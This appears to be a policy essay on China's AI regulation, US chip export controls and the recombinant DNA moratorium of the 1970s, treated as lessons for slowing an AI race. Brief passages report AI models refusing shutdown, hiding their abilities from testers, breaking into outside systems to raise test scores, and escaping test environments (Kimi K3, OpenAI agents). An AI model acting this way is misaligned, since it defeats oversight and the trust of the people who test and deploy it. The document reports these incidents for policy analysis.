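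| Profiling | Providers may not profile users from what they type | No such ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Overuse | Providers must guard all users against addiction | Providers must guard minors |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | Warnings, orders and suspension, but no fine of its own |

The accuracy clause had been the most difficult one for developers. Language models sometimes invent facts, and no company knew how to stop this completely, so every provider would have broken the draft rules from its first day. The research exemption matters more in a race because it excluded laboratories' unreleased models from the measures entirely. The removal of the fine matters least, since the maximum was only about $14,000. Some of the other deleted duties, such as checking users' identities, survive in older laws.

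The political clause changed little between the draft and the final text. Both require content to follow "socialist core values" and ban incitement to subvert the state. The final text also bans content that harms the nation's image, and lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Sun and Zeng recount in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and lawyers publicly criticised the draft during the CAC's comment period. In late April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to pay attention to developing general AI. Seven agencies then put their names to the final text, including the economic planning commission and the science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote growth. These events suggest pressure from people who wanted faster development, but don't prove why any particular clause changed.

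### More rules, and a target for using AI

Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that people could mistake for real, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes officials enforcing these rules within months, in some cases against people who used AI to impersonate public figures in live-streamed advertising. Labelling adds some work for a laboratory but doesn't slow its research.

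The national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The article provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not introduce a licensing or testing requirement for developers.

The government's plans for using AI are much more specific. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. The council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By December 2025, 602 million people in China used generative AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and over 90 percent of users chose Chinese models first, according to 鉅亨網's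 *中國生成式AI用戶突破6億 政策與技術雙引擎推動產業全面升級*. This preference makes regulation less of a competitive disadvantage for Chinese companies, because at home they compete mostly against one another, under the same rules.

Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users after two hours to take a break, and to hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. Chambers reports that such services need a security assessment once they reach certain sizes, such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check for compliance before listing them. In this case the government burdened a popular product because of harm to users. The CAC counted one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 as human-like, but two months of filings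 are too few to show whether the rules are deterring companies.

China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Research comes well before a bill, but agencies can meanwhile tighten or loosen their own measures within months, as they did in 2023, without going to the legislature.

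### Political control and catastrophic risk

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for very different dangers. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, one of which was a threat to the political regime. The number of Chinese AI safety rules is therefore a poor measure of how well China is guarding against a catastrophe.

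Of the 31 risks in the filing standard, eight fall under socialist core values and nine under discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not explicitly include help with biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would presumably count as endangering national security, but the tests sample what a chatbot tells its users. They do not measure how much a model could help a determined attacker, or what an agent might do by itself.

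Chinese documents do discuss those dangers, mostly as advice. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help make themselves more capable, and that people may fail to foresee or control its pace. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. It also calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks. But it names promoting innovation as the first task, and lists foreign export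 controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. Under guidelines from the CAC and two other agencies in May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Until it is in force, none of the binding rules described above requires developers to test specifically for catastrophic risks, unlike the EU's AI Act.

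Some Chinese researchers run such tests anyway. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. But it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

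Companies disclose less. That same month the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, an F in its AI Safety Index, while the best American company got a C+. The index gives credit for voluntary disclosure, which its compilers acknowledged is less customary in China, where companies also face more regulation. The grades are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what the companies do. The danger extends to Chinese models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

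The 2023 research exemption leaves the same gap as in Europe. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, hacking laws would apply afterwards, but the Interim Measures would not have required the laboratory to take any precautions.

### Between laxity and crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that this balance is stable. Her book *High Wire* (2024) studies how China regulated its internet companies. For years officials let them grow with little interference. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, and a few months later fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Investors pulled out, growth slowed, and by 2022 the leadership was again promising to support the industry.

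Zhang explains these swings by the structure of the Chinese state. Agencies follow the top leaders' priorities. While the leaders want growth, an agency that gets in the way takes a risk, so problems build up. When the leaders change their minds, the agencies all act at once to show their zeal, and few courts or companies can restrain them. Bad news moves slowly up the hierarchy, so the leaders learn late that things have gone too far.

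In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that AI is in the lax phase. She thinks the Interim Measures give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state supports them. This may help Chinese developers in the short run, but she warns that regulation could lag so far behind the technology that accidents happen. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, links the swings to leaders' confidence. Leaders tighten control when they feel China is strong and ease it when they fear it is falling behind.

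The softening of the 2023 draft fits both accounts. The events of 2026 fit them less well, because officials added rules for companions and agents one at a time, with no crackdown like that of 2020. A serious accident caused by a Chinese model would be a harder test of Zhang's theory, which predicts a sudden halt that would set the industry back much further than steady supervision would. Companies have no good way to plan for such a halt.

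### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American opponents of regulation often assume that China is racing to lead in AI. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that a contest for AI dominance is already under way and unavoidable. It calls China's safety culture deficient despite the country's regulations, and recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as it can.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the winner-takes-all race to AGI is largely a Western narrative, promoted mainly by American companies, commentators and officials. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government has a matching project, since its policies concentrate on putting AI to use. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages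 caution and can start a real one.

Chinese policy offers considerable support for his view. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for reaching AGI, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to emphasise applications. Translation can mislead here too, because the Chinese term in the Politburo's 2023 statement can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. The government has also so far let Chinese companies give away their best models, which it would have reason to stop if it expected a few months' lead to decide everything. But public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and the government's aims could change quickly if a breakthrough looked close.

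Some Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence that ended with AI improving itself and surpassing humans. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud computing, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Wu was speaking to Alibaba's cloud customers at a conference, so part of this was salesmanship, and neither man speaks for the state. But companies also run the American race, so if OpenAI's ambitions count as evidence of that race, Alibaba's should count as evidence of a Chinese one.

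In 2025 China set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI and announced another for new technologies that is meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. These sums show that AI is a priority, but not what kind of AI the government wants, because the same chips and data centres can train a frontier model or run software for factories and hospitals.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in AI development. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-owned China Daily called the proposal self-serving, and Global Times accused Anthropic of using a Cold War playbook, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human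 control*.

Amodei had not offered equal restraint. He also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers so that the United States would keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China's refusal looks like racing, but a government that cared only about its economy and independence would have turned that down too. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, cited in enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, similarly said that Beijing treats AI as a matter of national sovereignty and saw the appeal as an attempt to lock in the American advantage.

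China still acknowledged the danger. It released Framework 3.0 on the day of the spokesman's reply. The next day, the same spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

There is strong evidence that China is making a fast, well-funded effort to catch up, but only weak evidence that its leaders are seeking a decisive victory through superintelligence. The difference matters to an American government deciding whether to regulate, because a China determined to win such a race would exploit any American pause, whereas one that mainly fears being left behind might accept limits that applied to both countries. The refusal in September is consistent with either motive. The United States would learn more about Beijing's intentions by offering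 to slow both countries equally than by making an offer that would also keep China in second place.

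## Chip export controls: slowing the rival instead of oneself

A government that can't trust its rival to slow down can try to slow the rival by cutting off something it needs. This gives the leader more time to be careful and doesn't require the rival's agreement. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.8 raises the leader's safety from 25 to 50 percent. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed pairing a slowdown with tighter curbs on Chinese developers.

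The leader in that model uses any extra lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, but a real government may prefer the larger margin. A wider gap could also lead the follower to gamble while the leader pauses, as it can in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The case for controls as a safety measure therefore needs evidence that they lengthen the lead and that the leader uses the extra time for safety.

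### Why chips

Algorithms spread over the internet and researchers change jobs, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. American export controls also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

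Frontier developers also need chips in enormous numbers. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, the analyst Jimmy Goodrich expects data centres that may one day hold millions of them. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a country without new supplies falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has.

Control is still far from complete, because a single chip is small and valuable enough to smuggle, and a company can use one without owning it.

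### Rules and reversals, 2022–2025

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, imposed the first broad restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

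BIS closed that gap a year later. It replaced the data-exchange limit with one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area, and widened licensing to 43 countries to stop indirect shipments, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the processing power of its leading H100 but faster memory, so it was much better at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

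In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where chips went worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule gave close allies almost free access to chips, set national caps for dozens of countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, and denied access to arms-embargoed countries, including China. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the caps to wartime rationing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls on China and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

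Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

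CNA reports that Trump has since suggested China could buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This would keep China behind without cutting off its supply. The policy is coherent, but it differs from denying China the means to train frontier models.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had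 worldwide at the start of 2024.

The rule of 16 November 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes these main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. Officials will decide case by case.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
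- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media do not count towards the data-centre restriction.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

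At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and almost eleven years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model, but not to train a frontier model. It might also rent smaller amounts from many separate data centres, which would be awkward for training but adequate for serving customers. The rental threshold counts those data centres together only if they share resources or work.

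Chinese companies may also keep renting chips in data centres inside the United States, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) notes. This keeps the rental income with American firms and the chips under American jurisdiction.

The rule may not last in this form. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to expand the bureau's power under existing law. The administration is also divided. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A week later Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits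 Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Huang had resigned earlier in the month amid a scandal over suspected chip smuggling.

The rule also hurts other industries. Phones, televisions and cars use chips made with decade-old processes. The rule makes it harder for factories to show that these chips are not for AI, and TSMC has paused some shipments while it checks them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

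### Measurements, forecasts and claims

Few of the numbers in the debate over chip controls are measurements of what the controls have done.

| Subject | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | Nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, without the new rule | Forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited by The Business Times |
| Smuggling | Another 7 percent by the same date | The same forecast |
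| Smuggling | $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips; 1.5 million chips | Allegations reported by Tom's Hardware, the second from unnamed sources |
| Chinese output | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Estimate that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress in June 2025 |
| H200 sales | A "paucity of orders" | Remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, without a figure, in AsiaOne |
| Training with weaker chips | 2.8 million hours of H800 time for DeepSeek's V3 model | The company's own report on its final training run |

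The two smuggling allegations are hard to reconcile. Dividing $7.5 billion by 1.5 million chips gives $5,000 per chip, but an H100 costs around $30,000. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 250,000 chips. The allegations may describe different shipments or different kinds of chip, or one of them may be wrong.

Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Even if he is right, China's AI models can be much less far behind, because Chinese developers have trained on foreign chips and found ways to use them efficiently. His remark about H200 orders is weak evidence that the controls work, since the United States is willing to license those chips. He attributed the lack of orders to China's effort to build its own chips.

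### Did the controls lengthen the lead?

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on the H800, a slightly weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 limits. People often cite V3 as proof that the controls failed, but it is a poor test of strict controls because DeepSeek's skilled team had chips nearly as good as the best. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were.

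The seven-month average gap between the best American and Chinese models does not show whether the controls work either. They may have stopped China from catching up, but the gap could also exist if they had no effect. A proper test would compare China's progress with the progress it would have made with free access to chips, which no one can observe. China has also never faced a complete cut-off, because its companies could buy the H800 until late 2023, then the H20 until April 2025, and could rent better chips abroad throughout.

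The new rule could have a larger effect. If it removed all the rented computing power in the Institute for Progress's forecast and nothing replaced it, China would have about two-thirds of the computing power it would otherwise have had. China would need about seven months to make up the loss if its total doubled every year, or about three and a half if it doubled every six months. That is a large delay compared with the present lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since companies can move work to American data centres or Chinese chips, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware.

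Investors appeared to expect the rule to hurt China's AI developers and help its chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent, according to The Business Times. One day's price changes don't measure the rule's actual effect.

### What the United States did with the time

In October 2023, Biden tightened the chip controls and, within two weeks, signed an order that made developers share their safety test results. This was the clearest attempt to use the lead for safety. Trump ended that duty in January 2025 but kept the controls on China. The controls are now in their fifth year, and Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. The state laws don't depend on a longer lead, because they delay developers so little.

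Officials mostly justify the controls by what China might do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage", and the introduction to the 2026 rule refers to weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are good reasons to restrict a rival's military even if the controls create no extra time for safety work. But they are not reasons for a government to slow its own companies once the rival is further behind.

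Chip controls also don't reduce competition inside the United States. If OpenAI delays a model by three months, its customers are more likely to go to Anthropic or Google than to DeepSeek. Using the lead to gain time for safety would therefore take a rule that bound all the leading developers. So far the government has done much more to create the lead than to use it for safety.

### China's countermeasures

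China can also slow the United States by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. In December 2024 it responded to Biden's chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for semiconductors and military equipment.

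Each government has also used its controls to get the other's removed. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by those already on it. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce. Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that the American rule had closed a loophole in the blacklist, which the suspension reopened.

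China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Yet on 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It gave up little. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

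### Leverage or provocation

Critics argue that controls make the race worse. Chinese leaders who suspect that the United States wants to hold their country back can point to rules written to do so, and they have more reason to fund chips that no foreign government can cut off. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years, and that this timetable had accelerated.

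This effort began before the controls, as China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. The shortage of H200 orders also suggests that selling chips to China does not stop it. But controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips they might otherwise have rejected as slow or unreliable, and those purchases fund the development of better ones. Controls can therefore lengthen the lead for a few years but shorten it later.

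There is less evidence that controls prevent safety agreements. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed, but she blamed the smuggling scandal and the divisions it exposed in Washington. Three days after the new rule came out, Trump and Xi still agreed on human involvement in military decisions. China may also be holding back until it sees whether the truce survives January.

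Supporters of controls reply that a state far behind has more reason to bargain, because it cannot expect to win the race. The 2025 exchange shows that controls can get China to negotiate, but the two governments traded technology restrictions for minerals, not for safety commitments. A country that is behind may also reject a joint slowdown because the slowdown would keep it behind permanently. This was one of the Chinese objections to Amodei's proposal.

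Using controls as leverage also conflicts with using them to buy time. The United States can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to lift them, and lifting them would help China catch up. Doing so in return for safety commitments would make sense only if those commitments slowed both countries enough to make the American lead less important.

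## Recombinant DNA, 1974–1982: a moratorium under scientific and commercial competition

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked every laboratory in the world, including their own, to put off certain experiments. Unlike chip controls, which slow a rival without its consent, this moratorium was voluntary. Biologists had just learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Whoever used the method first could expect prizes and, before long, patents. Laboratories still kept to the pause for seven months, then resumed work under rules that scientists had largely written themselves.

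### From one laboratory's pause to a joint one

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed this part of the work that autumn, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson was well informed but not neutral, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, during most of the later dispute.

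Berg's decision to hold back did not bind other scientists. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other scientists began asking for plasmids, some of them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Berg as saying he was "really shocked".

He then tried to get everyone to stop at once. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

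- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter's eleven signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen, who both signed, were among the people best placed to do the experiments, so they were giving up their own lead.

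Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But scientists had little to gain from a secret breach, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed them. The moratorium was also easier to accept because it did not restrict most biological research and might end at an upcoming meeting.

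### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Some 60 came from outside the United States, including five from the Soviet Union. After three days of technical talks and arguments over whose research was most dangerous, several lawyers explained that an experiment that made someone ill could lead to lawsuits and to government agencies taking over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to set the rules themselves. The next day, all but four or five voted to replace the pause with safeguards.

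The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, and described four levels of containment for applying it.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from most cold-blooded animals |
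| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals, including humans |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Work that could make a dangerous germ much harder to treat |

The weakened bacteria were a new idea to most participants. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less, and participants agreed to share such strains freely. They also agreed to start with strict standards and change them as they learned more. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

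In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar statement. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, the strictest, and also required weakened bacteria for many experiments. The guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grantees and that most companies said they would follow them voluntarily.

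### A city council and Congress step in

Two weeks after the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a three-month halt to research at the P3 and P4 containment levels. The council extended the halt while a board of residents heard evidence, then allowed the work in early 1977 under the NIH rules, with some extra conditions. Harvard's special containment laboratory did not open until Halloween 1978, as Gil reported in *A Scientific Race* (1978). The council had lifted its halt more than a year and a half earlier, so the halt can explain only part of the delay.

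Because private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 that ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed its risks. Four committees held hearings, and one major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and other privately funded researchers to notify the government of their work, also failed to pass.

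It is hard to say exactly why the bills failed. Scientists lobbied against them, and evidence that the danger was smaller than feared emerged during the hearings. No one had fallen ill from the research, so the bills' sponsors could point only to a hypothetical harm, while legislators after the AI break-ins of 2026 could point to an actual one.

### The race to make insulin

People with diabetes then relied on insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. If bacteria could carry the human insulin gene, they could produce human insulin in large vats. Three groups tried this, and Stern (1995) compares their approaches in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*.

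William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) competed with rivals at Harvard to put the rat insulin gene into *E. coli*. In January 1977 a member of the UCSF team broke the guidelines, perhaps by mistake, by using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but not yet certified. Rutter halted the work when he learned of this, and about two months later the team repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid. The researchers announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the earlier attempt, which *Science* revealed months later. The rule had delayed them by a few months at most, and they still succeeded before the Harvard group.

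Human DNA was much harder to work with legally. The Asilomar statement had put it at moderate risk, but the NIH guidelines required P4 containment for cloning it, which hardly any laboratory outside the military could offer. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team, which had got bacteria to produce rat insulin by mid-1978, therefore took its materials to Porton Down, Britain's germ-warfare research centre. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls showering in and out and keeping gas masks ready in case the laboratory had to be sterilised. The team had one month there, but it found out too late that its source material had become contaminated during preparations for the trip, and it went home without a result. Axel Ullrich of the UCSF team tried in France, where the rules were slightly looser, at a laboratory owned by the drug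 company Eli Lilly, but his materials were contaminated on the way.

Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded in 1976, had its gene built from chemicals. An earlier artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years, but Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, had cut the time to weeks. Stern says that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's scientists needed only minimal precautions and could work in a leased warehouse. On 24 August 1978 they produced human insulin in bacteria. (As a private company, Genentech was not formally bound by the guidelines anyway, although its university partners could be.)

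Scientists at Asilomar worried that natural DNA from mammals might contain hidden viruses, which a gene assembled from a known sequence could not. Making the same protein in the same species of bacterium therefore required a germ-warfare laboratory when the gene came from natural DNA, but only a warehouse when it was synthetic.

The rules clearly hurt the losers. Without the P4 requirement, Gilbert could have thrown out the contaminated sample and started again the next week. It is less clear that the rules decided who won. Stern thinks Harvard might at best have roughly tied with Genentech if the month at Porton Down had gone well, and that Ullrich would have finished later even if his experiment had worked. He gives more weight to the groups' aims. The university scientists chose to copy natural genes because this taught them how genes work, and they had students to train. Genentech wanted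 a product and would have gone bankrupt without one. It had also practised on a simpler hormone, somatostatin, in 1977.

Looser rules might have led Harvard to start on human DNA a year earlier instead of working with rats, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. Even so, the guidelines seem to have widened an advantage Genentech already had. When one route became too difficult, competitors in the race turned to an exempt method or went to another country.

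### Why the guidelines loosened

NIH began to relax its rules in December 1978. The 1976 version had no procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that proposals to loosen the rules could therefore look like violations. Under the new version, anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it for comment, and the committee would debate it in public.

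In January 1980 NIH relaxed the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of the research. In July 1981 it exempted most K-12 work. By then David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, wanted to make the whole code voluntary and drop its penalties. The committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a much lighter version that stayed mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

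The scientific case for relaxing the rules was good, at least for K-12. Two British researchers had already told the Asilomar meeting that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. Biologists also found that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium carrying raw animal DNA would often fail to make the protein. The evidence was weaker for the other host organisms whose rules NIH relaxed.

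Competition also pushed toward deregulation. By the summer of 1978 companies were paying for all three insulin projects, and two American teams had gone abroad because of a shortage of laboratories at home. In her 1994 book *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright argues that industrial interests and fear of foreign rivals did much to drive deregulation in both the United States and Britain, and that the scientific debate had narrowed to the risk of epidemics.

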